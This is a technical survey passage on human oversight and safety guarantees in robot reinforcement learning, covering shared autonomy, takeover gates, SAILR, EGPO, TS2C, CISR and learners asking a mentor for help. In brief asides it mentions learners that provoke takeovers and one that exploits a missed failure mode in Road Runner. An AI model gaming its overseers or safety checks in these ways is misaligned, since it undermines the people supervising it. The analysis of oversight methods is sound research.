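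*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that a robot can need fewer manual resets while still relying on a prepared workspace, a backup controller or expert corrections. Fang and colleagues prepared FIND's workspace by choosing tasks that undo each other, and they recorded 50 demonstrations of each. Their approach would be harder to use for gluing parts or cutting material, because after a finished attempt the robot cannot practise again until someone supplies new parts.

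## Dividing control between person and machine by degree

In the methods described so far, the learner, the operator or a recovery program determines each action alone. In shared autonomy, the person's input and the machine's determine the action together. Researchers have used this to help people fly drones and operate robot arms.

### When blending goes wrong

The simplest form is a weighted average:

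a = λ·a_human + (1 − λ)·a_machine

The weight λ is the person's share of control. A takeover is the special case in which λ is always 0 or 1.

Suppose a box lies on the road 20 metres ahead, and a car has to pass at least 2 metres to one side of it. The person chooses a heading 10° to the left, and the machine chooses one 10° to the right. Either heading would take the car past the box 3.5 metres to the side, but their average is straight ahead. Giving the person more weight may not help, because with λ = 0.7 the car heads 4° to the left and is only 1.4 metres off centre when it reaches the box. Any weight between about 0.22 and 0.78 causes a collision.

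Blending two safe actions is reliable only if every action between them is also safe. Any blend of two sufficiently strong braking forces is strong enough, but blending a path to the left of an obstacle with one to the right can steer the robot into it.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, also object that blending needs input from the person at every step. Blending may make each movement easier, but it doesn't reduce the time the person spends controlling the machine or the attention required.

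### Choosing an acceptable action near the person's

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine train a critic that takes both the state and the person's command as input. The program discards every action whose value falls below a threshold, then executes the remaining action closest to the command, rather than averaging the command with the machine's own action.

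In the example, suppose the critic accepts any heading at least 6° to either side. If the person steers 3° to the left, the car heads 6° to the left, but if the person steers 8° to the left, the car heads 8° to the left. The higher the threshold, the more decisions pass from the person to the machine. The protection depends on the critic's accuracy, since a critic that wrongly accepts driving straight ahead will let the car hit the box.

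Twelve people tried the method in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft, and four flew a real quadrotor with it. The assistance helped in both studies, though four pilots are too few to show how well it works for people in general. *AvE* (2020) extends this approach by also encouraging states in which the player has more control over the craft. Simulated pilots landed more often with this addition. In all these experiments, the pilot flies throughout, so the assistance improves the result without reducing physical involvement or attention.

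### Limits on how often the machine overrides the person

The threshold controls the level of assistance only indirectly, and someone has to tune it by hand. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2022) limits the number of overrides instead. A soft constraint adds a penalty for overrides to the reward, and a hard constraint sets a maximum number. The paper reports better results than the earlier method, without the hand-tuned threshold.

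Suppose the machine loses 1 point for each override. It will correct a command that would lose 10 points by causing a crash, but not one that would lose 0.5 points by causing a slight drift off course. If the machine instead has a hard limit of five overrides, it has to let a sixth dangerous command through.

The machine is overriding the person here, so fewer overrides mean more human control. In training under human oversight, the person overrides the machine, and the aim is to reduce human control. Penalizing overrides still makes sense after this reversal, and HACO's takeover cost is an example. A hard limit on overrides would be dangerous, because an operator who had reached it could not prevent the next collision. Choosing the nearest acceptable action could also protect a learner, but this requires an already reliable critic, which a new learner doesn't have.

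### Full control with adjustable influence on learning

In *Toward Human-in-the-loop AI*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023) let the person take full control but varied how strongly each correction affected the policy. Their method, Hug-DRL, trained a simulated car to change lanes and overtake. Turning the steering wheel more than 5° gave the person control, and the learner regained it once the wheel had been still for 0.2 seconds.

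The policy copies a correction only if the critic rates it above the learner's own action. The greater the advantage, the more the correction counts. Its weight also shrinks by a constant factor with each episode. If that factor were 0.99, a correction would count 37% as much after 100 episodes.

Ten people supervised training in two ways. Under continuous guidance, they watched all 500 episodes and drove 25.0% of the steps. Under intermittent guidance, they could take part in only 30 of every 100 episodes, and the screens were off for the rest. They drove 14.9% of the steps and rated their workload lower. The difference in the learner's reward was not statistically significant.

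Intermittent guidance therefore reduced physical effort, and it cut monitoring time by about 70% if episodes were of similar length. But nobody was watching the other 350 episodes to prevent a collision, which in the simulator only meant starting a new episode. People also drove about half the steps in the episodes they watched, so the work was more concentrated. The same people did the continuous sessions later, after more practice, which also weakens the comparison.

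In a separate experiment, fifteen people helped already trained cars for ten episodes and then left them to drive alone for twenty. The table shows the average reward.

| How the learner used corrections | With people helping | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hug-DRL, with a variable weight | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| Imitation with a fixed weight | 1.06 | 0.76 |
| In the critic only | 1.03 | 0.19 |

All three looked equally good while people were helping. The third did much worse afterwards, though its rewards also varied the most.

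Wu and colleagues conclude that supervisors need no particular skill, but their evidence is weak. Average reward was −0.21 with practised participants and −0.48 with unpractised ones. With ten people in each group, a real difference could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Merging both actions in the critic

Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, blend the values of the two actions instead of the actions themselves. During an intervention, their simulated car carries out the person's steering. Training then moves the combined value

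λ·Q(s, a_human) + (1 − λ)·Q(s, a_learner)

towards the usual target, r + γ·Q(s′, a′). They call the method iDDQN.

Suppose the learner proposes driving straight ahead, but the person steers left. The critic assigns 0.2 to driving straight and 0.4 to steering left, and the target is 0.9. With λ = 0.5, the combined value is 0.3, which is 0.6 below the target. An update with a step size of 0.1 raises both values by 0.06. Driving straight therefore gets credit for the result of steering left, the same mistake as crediting a robot's rejected push with the operator's success. With λ = 1, only the executed action gets credit.

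The table shows average rewards per episode. An episode counted as a success once its reward exceeded 1,000.

| Weight λ on the human action | Training road | Unfamiliar road |
|---|---|---|
| Falling from 1 to 0 | 859 | 235 |
| 1 | 812 | 157 |
| 0.5 | 695 | 82 |
| 0 (no human input) | 762 | 78 |

On the training road, equal weighting did worse than no human input. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute this to conflicts between the person's actions and the learner's. Splitting the credit could cause such conflicts. The evidence is weak because they ran each version with human input only twice and rewards varied considerably between episodes.

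People intervened on a schedule, every 20,000 steps and at most five times. This requires little physical effort or attention, but it can't protect a car from dangers that arise between interventions. The experiments didn't measure workload or the number of collisions in training.

A separate program later estimated what the learner would have done over the next four steps without each intervention. Its results matched the person's decision 94.2% of the time. Such a program could help identify unnecessary takeovers, though its crash predictions were less accurate on the unfamiliar road (83%) than on the training road (93%).

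### Short takeovers and human ratings in AGSA

Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, replace constant monitoring with a learned gate. Their method, AGSA, still needs a person to drive. Each time the gate requests help, the person does three things:

1. They say whether the situation really called for help.
2. They control the car for four steps.
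3. They say whether this short drive was better than their previous one, worse or about the same.

The comparisons train a reward model. If the model gives one drive a total score of 2 and another 1, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−1), or 73%. The gate then learns from this model and the person's verdicts on earlier requests. It learns to request help when the estimated long-term result is better with the person in control.

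As in RLIF, the learner receives a reward of −1 for the action just before a request and 0 otherwise, but here the gate determines when the penalty applies. The learner never trains on the person's driving, so it can't learn bad habits directly from clumsy corrections.

Xue and colleagues tested AGSA in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience of it. They added random control delays and speed changes to make the students' help less reliable. The table covers 20,000 training steps per method, averaged over three runs. The safety cost counts collisions and departures from the road.

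| Method | Steps involving the person | Safety cost in training | Safety cost per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 100% | 64 | 6.05 | 17% |
| RLIF | 100% | 63 | 3.90 | 19% |
| EnsembleDAgger | 86.5% | 55 | 8.38 | 0% |
| Gate that copies human takeovers | 47% | 66 | 1.92 | 0% |
| AGSA | 39.5% | 51 | 5.78 | 40% |

AGSA had about 20% fewer violations in training than PVP or RLIF and produced a more capable policy. That policy was not especially safe, with almost six violations per test episode. It committed more violations than RLIF's policy, partly because it got further along the route.

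The first column includes monitoring, so PVP and RLIF score 100% however little the person drives. The column therefore doesn't show that AGSA reduced physical effort. In Peng and colleagues' earlier keyboard experiments, people using PVP drove 37% of the steps, about the same share as with AGSA.

AGSA seemed to require less attention. Participants rated the concentration it needed at 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF. They also found it less stressful.

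But they could hardly have stepped away, because 7,900 steps of human control in four-step turns means about 1,975 requests for help, or one every ten steps. At ten steps a second, the rate in HACO's driving sessions, the car would request help once a second and each turn would last 0.4 seconds, far less than a driver needs to respond. A simulator can pause to give the person time, which isn't possible in a moving car.

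Longer turns made learning worse in tests where programs acted as the person, though they might allow fewer requests. Extending each turn from four steps to ten cut the average score from 94 to 31 on a hopping task and from 118 to 64 on a walking task.

Xue and colleagues also derive a limit on the safety cost of the combined system. It is the lower of the person's cost and the learner's, plus an allowance for errors in the reward model:

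ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the model's largest error at any step. The discount factor is 0.99, which makes the allowance 10,000 times ε, so an error of only 0.001 permits an extra cost of 10. The limit is too loose for an operator to use in deciding when it is safe to stop watching.

### Switching control as a cooperative game

LazyDAgger included switching costs in its measure of the operator's burden. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) uses them to decide who should have control. It models the person and the machine as players in a game who both act to minimise the same total cost.

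Suppose the machine has control, and leaving it in control would cost D more in future than giving control to the person. A takeover costs h for the person, and requesting one costs a for the machine. If the machine hasn't requested a takeover, the person's attempt to override it succeeds with probability p. The expected savings are:

| Choice | Expected saving |
|---|---|
| The machine keeps control | 0 |
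| The person overrides the machine | p·D − h |
| The machine requests a takeover and the person accepts | D − h − a |

An override is the best choice when D is between h/p and a/(1 − p). This range exists only if

p ≥ h/(h + a)

With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, p must be at least 0.6 for an override to be the best choice. If p is 0.7, an override is best when D is between 0.43 and 0.67, and a requested takeover is best above that range. If p is 0.5, an override is never best, and a requested takeover is worthwhile only when D exceeds 0.5.

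In this last case, the published rule keeps the machine in control slightly longer, until D reaches h/p = 0.6, although a requested takeover would already save 0.05 at D = 0.55.

In the other paper, on switching authority in human-robot teams, Banik and Hovakimyan use p for the likelihood that the person steps in at all. A distracted operator has a low p, so the system should rely on requests from the machine. This is sensible if attention fades during long sessions, but the machine must be able to detect when it needs help.

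They simulated a quadrotor descending to a target height. Their rule gave a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant automatic control. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%. A simple rule that switched whenever the tracking error crossed a threshold had a total cost of 55.3, higher than either form of constant control. In a lane-keeping simulation, Banik and Hovakimyan report a worst-case cost 18.65% below that of constant automatic control, but only about 1% below that of constant human control.

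The simulated person controlled the quadrotor 56% of the time. This takes less physical effort than constant human control, but the person must still pay attention so they can override the machine. Neither paper's experiments involved real people.

The calculations also assume that both controllers are fixed and that D is known. But a learner keeps changing, and early in training nobody knows how poorly it will perform if left in control. The rule also weighs collisions against the effort of a takeover, so if h is high enough, it leaves the learner in control despite a risk of damage.

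## What safety during training can be guaranteed

Suppose a robot trains for 100,000 steps, the learner proposes a dangerous action at 1% of them, and the gate misses 1% of those proposals. If every miss causes an accident, the expected number of accidents is

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10

To reduce the expected number of accidents to 0.1, the gate must miss no more than one dangerous proposal in 10,000. Even then, there is about a 10% chance of at least one accident.

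Showing that a gate is this reliable takes about 30,000 dangerous proposals without a miss. If the gate missed one in 10,000, its chance of catching all n dangerous proposals would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 30,000. At one dangerous proposal per hundred steps, the test would take three million steps, or 83 hours at ten steps a second. This is thirty times as long as the training run the gate is meant to protect. If the gate missed one proposal during the test, the test would need about 47,000 dangerous proposals in all to support the same conclusion.

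A test result applies only to the kinds of danger in the test. In the game Road Runner, for example, the learner found a way of dying that the classifier missed, and repeated it. A mathematical guarantee can cover any action the learner proposes, but only if its assumptions about the overseer hold.

### Comparing the learner's risk with a backup policy's

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, proved a guarantee of safety during training for their method, SAILR. It uses a backup policy, a controller trusted to keep the machine safe, for example by braking to a halt. The backup policy doesn't need to be able to do the task.

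A critic Q̄(s, a) estimates the risk of an accident if the robot carries out action a in state s and the backup policy controls it from then on. Q̄(s, μ) is the risk if the backup policy, μ, takes control immediately. It does so when

Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η

Suppose a plug is to the left of its socket and the backup policy would withdraw it. The risk is 0.01 for withdrawing, 0.02 for moving right and 0.90 for pushing down. With η = 0.05, the gate allows moving right and blocks pushing down.

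Comparing risks also helps when both options are risky. If the plug has jammed, the backup policy's action, withdrawing it, might have a risk of 0.80, and the learner's action, wriggling it free, a risk of 0.78. A gate with a fixed risk limit of 0.5 would give control to the backup policy, even though withdrawing is slightly more dangerous. SAILR's gate compares the two risks and lets the learner try to free the plug.

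After a takeover, the backup policy brings the robot to safety. The learner's record of the attempt ends at the proposed action that was blocked, with a penalty of 1, so the learner gets no credit for the rescue. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these records.

### SAILR's three limits

Wagener and colleagues prove separate limits for training, for use without the gate, and for performance at the task:

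- accident risk during training: at most b + (σ + η)/(1 − γ)
- accident risk of the learned policy without the gate: at most b + (σ + η)/(1 − γ) + ε
- task reward lost compared with the best policy: at most 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

Here b is the critic's estimate of the backup policy's risk from the starting position, and σ allows for the critic underestimating the risk at each step. ε is how far the learned policy falls short on the modified task, in which a blocked proposal ends the attempt. P is the probability that the gate would override the best policy during an attempt.

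If the critic is accurate and η = 0, training is at least as safe as running the backup policy alone. The learned policy is also as safe as the backup policy, up to the error ε. The backup policy has to be safe from the starting position, but not from every state the robot could reach.

If the backup policy has a 1% risk of an accident per attempt, the guarantee still allows ten accidents over 1,000 attempts of 100 steps each, as many as in the opening example.

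The risk is also discounted, so an accident at step t counts as γ^t of an accident. With γ = 0.99, an accident at step 120, the limit for the USB task, counts as 0.30 of an accident. A guarantee that the risk is at most 1% could therefore allow a true risk of up to 3.3%. With no time limit, a robot could have an accident in every attempt and still stay within the guarantee, as long as each accident happened after about 458 steps.

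The error ε can also make the guarantee for the learned policy meaningless. If each step earns at most 1, the discounted total is at most 100. A policy that falls short by 1% of that total has ε = 1, and the guarantee then allows an accident in every attempt. To add no more than one percentage point to the risk, ε must be at most 0.01. A larger penalty for blocked proposals makes the safety limit less sensitive to ε, but Wagener and colleagues found that it also reduced the task reward.

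The limit on lost reward shows how much the robot can lose if the gate is overcautious. The loss can be up to 200 × 0.05 = 10 points out of 100, plus ε, if P is 5%, and all 100 if P is 50%. The published formula rounds up for simplicity, and an earlier line of the proof gives about half these losses. Either way, a gate that often blocks the best way to do a task can prevent the robot from learning it.

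### Safe training and an unsafe learned policy

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. A small point robot earned rewards for moving quickly along a circle, part of which lay outside the permitted area. A running robot had to keep one part of its body within a certain height range. SAILR had far fewer violations during training than three methods that build a safety constraint into learning. For the running robot, it had fewer violations by several orders of magnitude, and its reward after training was similar to that of one of the other methods.

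The theory explains only part of this success. One version for the point robot used η = 0.08, and two versions for the running robot used η = 0.2. With γ = 0.99, these thresholds add 8 and 20 to the upper limit on a probability, which can't exceed 1. The limit therefore guarantees nothing in these cases, although the gate worked well. The guarantee can be meaningful for the versions that used η = 0, if their critics were accurate.

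Another experiment used an inaccurate model, in which the point robot had half its true mass. At its top speed of 2 units, the robot needs about 2 units of distance to brake, but the model predicted 1. When the critic counted only actual violations as dangerous, violations built up during training and learning became unstable. There were far fewer violations when the critic also counted coming close to the boundary as dangerous. The same error could occur when a real robot picks up a heavy object, if its model doesn't include the extra weight.

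Another version for the running robot checked only whether the next step would break the height limit. It had no violations in training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without the gate. Versions that planned 16 steps ahead produced safe policies.

Wagener and colleagues think the one-step rule failed because it sometimes blocked every action. Their guarantee requires the gate to permit at least one action in every state, and SAILR's rule does this by never blocking the action with the lowest estimated risk. Suppose a robot can wait and earn nothing, or step onto a ledge and earn a reward of 1, after which the gate blocks every action it proposes. The penalty of 1 arrives one step later and is discounted to 0.99, so stepping onto the ledge is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Because waiting is worth less, the robot learns to step onto the ledge, and it falls when the gate is absent.

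Human takeovers can easily break this requirement because people often respond to the situation rather than to a single action, as they did in the HG-DAgger and Q-OIL studies. An operator who thinks the car is too close to the edge may take the wheel even if the learner is already steering back. Such an operator can keep training safe, but SAILR's guarantee for the learned policy would not apply.

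### Overseers that must be reliable in every state

In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021), the overseer is an expert program that can already drive. The method, EGPO, accepts the learner's action if the expert would choose it with a probability of at least p. Otherwise, the expert acts.

Their guarantee assumes that, in every state, the expert's probability of choosing an unsafe action is at most e. The expected discounted number of failures during training is then at most

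e/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/p + K·γ/(1 − γ))

where K is the size of the largest set of actions that the gate accepts in any state. The gate works because an unsafe action can pass only if the expert would also be fairly likely to choose it. If the expert rarely chooses unsafe actions, few of them can pass.

Suppose the expert makes one unsafe choice in 10,000, γ is 0.99, p is 0.5 and K is 1. If steering and acceleration each run from −1 to 1, K = 1 means that the gate accepts up to a quarter of all possible actions. The limit is

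0.0001 × 100 × (1 + 2 + 99) = 1.02

This limit allows about one failure per attempt. Lowering it to about 0.01 failures per attempt would require an expert that makes at most one unsafe choice in a million. With a stricter gate that accepted a tenth as many actions, the limit for the original expert would be at most 0.13, but the learner would have less freedom to explore.

The assumption about every state is also hard to satisfy. At 10 m/s, even a perfect driver cannot avoid hitting a wall half a metre ahead. SAILR avoids this problem by considering the backup policy's risk from the start of the attempt.

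Peng and colleagues also had to keep the learner from provoking takeovers, as HACO later did with its takeover cost. Their method, EGPO, limits the number of takeovers per episode and automatically increases the penalty when the learner exceeds the limit. In driving simulations, EGPO was safer than the comparison methods during training and in tests.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) points out that EGPO needs an expert that already performs well at the target task. The paper's method uses a guide that only has to know how to stay safe, so the same guide can help with different tasks. EGPO makes more sense when the expert can't be used after training, for example because it is a person.

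Li and colleagues replaced the expert program with a human driver in HACO. A person can fail by making a dangerous correction or by missing a takeover. Suppose that, in every state, the probability of a dangerous correction is at most e, and the probability that the learner proposes a dangerous action and the person misses it is at most m. The discounted risk is then at most

(e + m)/(1 − γ)

In the opening example, m is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. With γ = 0.99 and perfect corrections, the limit is 0.01 per attempt. For the limit to hold for any learner, however, m must cover a learner that proposes something dangerous at every step. This raises m to 0.01 and the limit to 1. A human overseer's guarantee therefore depends on how often the learner creates danger, unless the person almost never misses it.

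HACO's drivers had about one collision per 1,000 steps. If that average were also the highest rate in any state, the limit would be 0.1 per attempt. The true worst case is probably much higher, because when an obstacle suddenly appears, several proposed actions go through before even an attentive driver can react.

### A gate for an imperfect teacher

EGPO's gate can also prevent a learner from becoming better than its expert. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cautious teacher that always stays behind a slow car. Whenever the learner tries to overtake, its action differs from the teacher's, so the gate blocks it.

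Their method, TS2C, compares expected results instead. The teacher takes over if

V_teacher(s) − average of Q_teacher(s, a) > τ

where the average is over the actions the learner might choose in state s. V_teacher is the expected return if the teacher acts now, and Q_teacher is the expected return if the learner acts once and the teacher continues. The learner may overtake if the teacher's critic predicts that doing so will cost at most τ.

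The expected return of the teacher and learner together is at least

J_teacher − (1 − β)·τ/(1 − γ)

where β measures the teacher's share of control, giving more weight to states in which the two policies differ more. With β = 0.2, τ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, they can score at most 4 points less than the teacher. The corresponding allowance for a gate that compares actions grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 here instead of 100.

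To include safety, Xue and colleagues subtract w points from the reward for each violation. The expected number of violations during training, again discounted, is then at most

C_teacher + (1 − β)·τ/(w·(1 − γ)) + (J_mixed − J_teacher)/w

C_teacher is the teacher's number of violations, and J_mixed is the return under shared control, without the safety penalty. Suppose C_teacher is 0.01, w is 100, and the learner's faster driving raises the return by 5 points. The limit is then 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.10, ten times the teacher's figure. The last term, which is half of the total, arises because the guarantee covers reward and safety combined, so faster driving can offset additional collisions.

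A higher w reduces this exchange, but the gate must then predict rare accidents more accurately. Averaging over the learner's possible actions can also let rare bad actions through. If 4% of the actions would each lose 1 point and the rest would lose nothing, the average loss is 0.04. With τ = 0.05, the learner keeps control and may carry out one of the bad actions. SAILR instead checks the specific action the learner proposes.

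The abstract says that the teacher's performance doesn't affect the safety guarantee. This is true of a slow or inefficient teacher but not a reckless one, because C_teacher is the first term in the limit. Training the teacher's critic also carries some risk, because random disturbances must first be added to the teacher's actions so that the critic's training data covers a wider range of states. In the paper's simulations, learners trained this way outperformed imperfect teachers while keeping violations low.

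### Surrounding the danger with a rescue zone

Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, set conditions under which no violations occur in training at all. Their method, CISR, defines a zone in which a rescue starts automatically. Training is safe if

- the zone contains every unsafe state
- no single action can take the learner from outside the zone directly into an unsafe state
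- the rescue always brings the learner to a safe state

These conditions depend on speed, but not on the learning algorithm or how often the learner makes mistakes. A robot arm moving at 10 cm per second travels 1 cm in a tenth of a second, so a zone around a camera must extend at least 1 cm beyond it, even if a program can stop the arm instantly. If a person has to stop the arm, the zone must extend about 11 cm further, based on the average reaction time of 1.14 seconds in real cars, and further for slower people. Such a zone can't protect a socket, because the plug has to touch it.

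CISR has a separate condition for safety after training. The rescues allowed per attempt plus the violations allowed during training must not exceed the violations that would be acceptable without the rescuer. If one violation in ten attempts is acceptable and none are allowed during training, the final policy may trigger at most one rescue in ten attempts. The condition assumes the worst case, in which every rescue prevents a violation.

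Turchetta and colleagues tested several rescue rules in Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game used in the shared-autonomy studies. The narrow and wide rules both moved the spacecraft to a safe position and set its speed to zero, but they differed in how much room they allowed it first. The table gives averages for ten learners.

| Rescue rule | Failures during training | Failure rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
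| Narrow throughout | 1.0 | 30.0% |
| Wide throughout | 3.4 | 17.6% |
| Narrow at first, then wide | 1.6 | 10.5% |
| No rescues | 1,228.8 | 7.9% |

The narrow rule gave the safest training but the least safe policy, because it kept learners away from many of the situations they would face later. Switching to the wide rule gave almost the same final performance as training without rescues, with nearly 800 times fewer failures. The rescue rules did not prevent every failure, so they did not fully meet the conditions for safe training.

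In a second experiment, on a grid with dangerous lakes, training also depended on where a rescue left the learner. Returning it to the previous square helped it reach the goal, but its performance then stopped improving because mistakes set it back so little. Returning it to the start discouraged it from exploring far enough to find the goal. The best approach used the first kind of rescue early in training and then switched to the second. CISR found this sequence by training 30 learners, which would take a long time on real robots. In Lunar Lander, however, a sequence found with one type of learner also worked for learners with different networks or noisier sensors.

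An operator could use the same approach: early in training, the operator would help the robot continue from where it went wrong, and later would make it start again. But an operator can't set a falling aircraft's speed to zero, and a real rescue takes time and can fail.

The next table shows what each method would need to guarantee a risk of at most about 1% per attempt during training, with γ = 0.99. The EGPO row uses the gate from the earlier example.

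| Method | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SAILR | Backup policy with a 0.5% risk, and σ + η of at most 0.00005 |
| EGPO | Expert that makes at most one unsafe choice in a million, in every state |
| Human overseer | At most one dangerous correction or missed danger per 10,000 steps, in every state |
| TS2C | Teacher with a 0.5% risk, τ/w of at most 0.00005, and no higher return than the teacher's |
| CISR | No missed triggers and no failed rescues |

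HACO's drivers averaged ten collisions in 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes at ten steps a second. All of these methods also need the gate to be active throughout training, so if the gate is a person, monitoring time doesn't fall.

### Why rare requests for help can fail

If the learner decides when to request help, the person could do something else between requests. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether a learner can stay almost as safe as the person helping it (the "mentor") while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

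At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the learner's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The learner never sees the probabilities, only the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

Measuring safety by the product of the chances of surviving each step makes the problem much harder than ordinary learning, where a falling average error is enough. If a learner makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but it has made ten times as many mistakes. If each mistake can be fatal, its chance of survival has fallen too.

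Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps at which it asks a mentor for help shrinks toward zero, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and the learner can't learn anything about the other sections from the mentor's answer in that one.

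Suppose there are 20,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million steps. At least 95% of the sections then contain no request. The learner can only guess there, so it chooses wrongly about 475,000 times. In the paper's construction, a wrong action can have an average risk of only 1 in 80,000. The expected total is still

475,000/80,000 ≈ 5.9

which leaves a survival chance of about 0.3%. More requests would help, but as long as their share of steps approaches zero, a long enough run can contain too many sections for the learner to ask about.

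### When requests can become rare

The result changes if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that this set has limited complexity by standard measures from learning theory. For one of these measures, they also assume that the situations are not too concentrated in a few places.

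They also assume that similar situations call for similar behaviour. If the mentor's action in situation x′ is used in situation x, the resulting loss of safety must be at most

L × distance between x and x′

for some fixed number L. Without any such assumption, a single wrong action could be fatal, and the learner could not avoid every mistake.

The algorithm gives each possible policy a weight. At each step, it asks the mentor for help with a set probability. After each of these random requests, it lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently from the mentor. At other steps, it selects a policy according to the weights. It follows that policy only if the mentor chose the same action in a sufficiently similar situation, and otherwise asks for help.

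Under these assumptions, both the regret and the share of steps with requests approach zero as the run gets longer. How quickly this happens depends on n, the number of values needed to describe a situation. The algorithm's probability of asking at random is T^(−1/(4n+2)) for a run of T steps, which gives the following shares:

| Values describing the situation | Random requests in 1 million steps | Random requests in 1 billion steps |
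|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 37% | 23% |
| 6 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 72% | 61% |

Describing a tool's position and orientation takes six values. A robot that used only those values would make random requests on more than half of its first million steps, and it would make further requests in unfamiliar situations. At ten steps a second, a million steps take 28 hours and a billion take about three years. This algorithm would therefore not save a robot operator much time, though another might need fewer requests.

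### The mentor and the real operator

The assumption about similar situations is hard to meet during contact. One millimetre can separate a plug that fits from one that bends the pins, so L would have to be very large, and the guaranteed limit on regret grows with L. Turchetta and colleagues raise the same objection to smoothness assumptions in driving, where a small change in steering can decide whether a car passes safely or crashes. Plaut and colleagues respond that the assumption only requires some description of the situation in which dangerous and safe cases are far apart, even if they are physically close. The robot still needs a reliable way to measure that distance.

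The mentor also has to answer before the robot acts, so the theory suits only machines that can safely wait. The theory assumes the mentor follows a fixed policy, but a real operator's answers may vary from one attempt to the next. A real operator's answers are also often no better than the robot's own actions, by the Q-OIL study's measure.

Regret compares the learner with the mentor, so low regret does not guarantee safety if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a one in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, its chance of surviving 100,000 steps is about 0.005%. A learner that is certain to cause a catastrophe then has a regret of only 0.005 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

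The comparison also uses the situations the learner reached, not those the mentor would have reached. If the learner drives too fast and an obstacle appears 12 metres ahead, the mentor would crash from there too, so that step adds no regret. The earlier choice of speed adds regret only if its safety score already includes the later danger. The theory is therefore better suited to accidents that a correct action can still prevent at the last moment than to those caused by an early mistake. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether a learner that gets only one attempt, and whose actions have irreversible effects, can do nearly as well as possible while requesting help on a vanishing share of steps.
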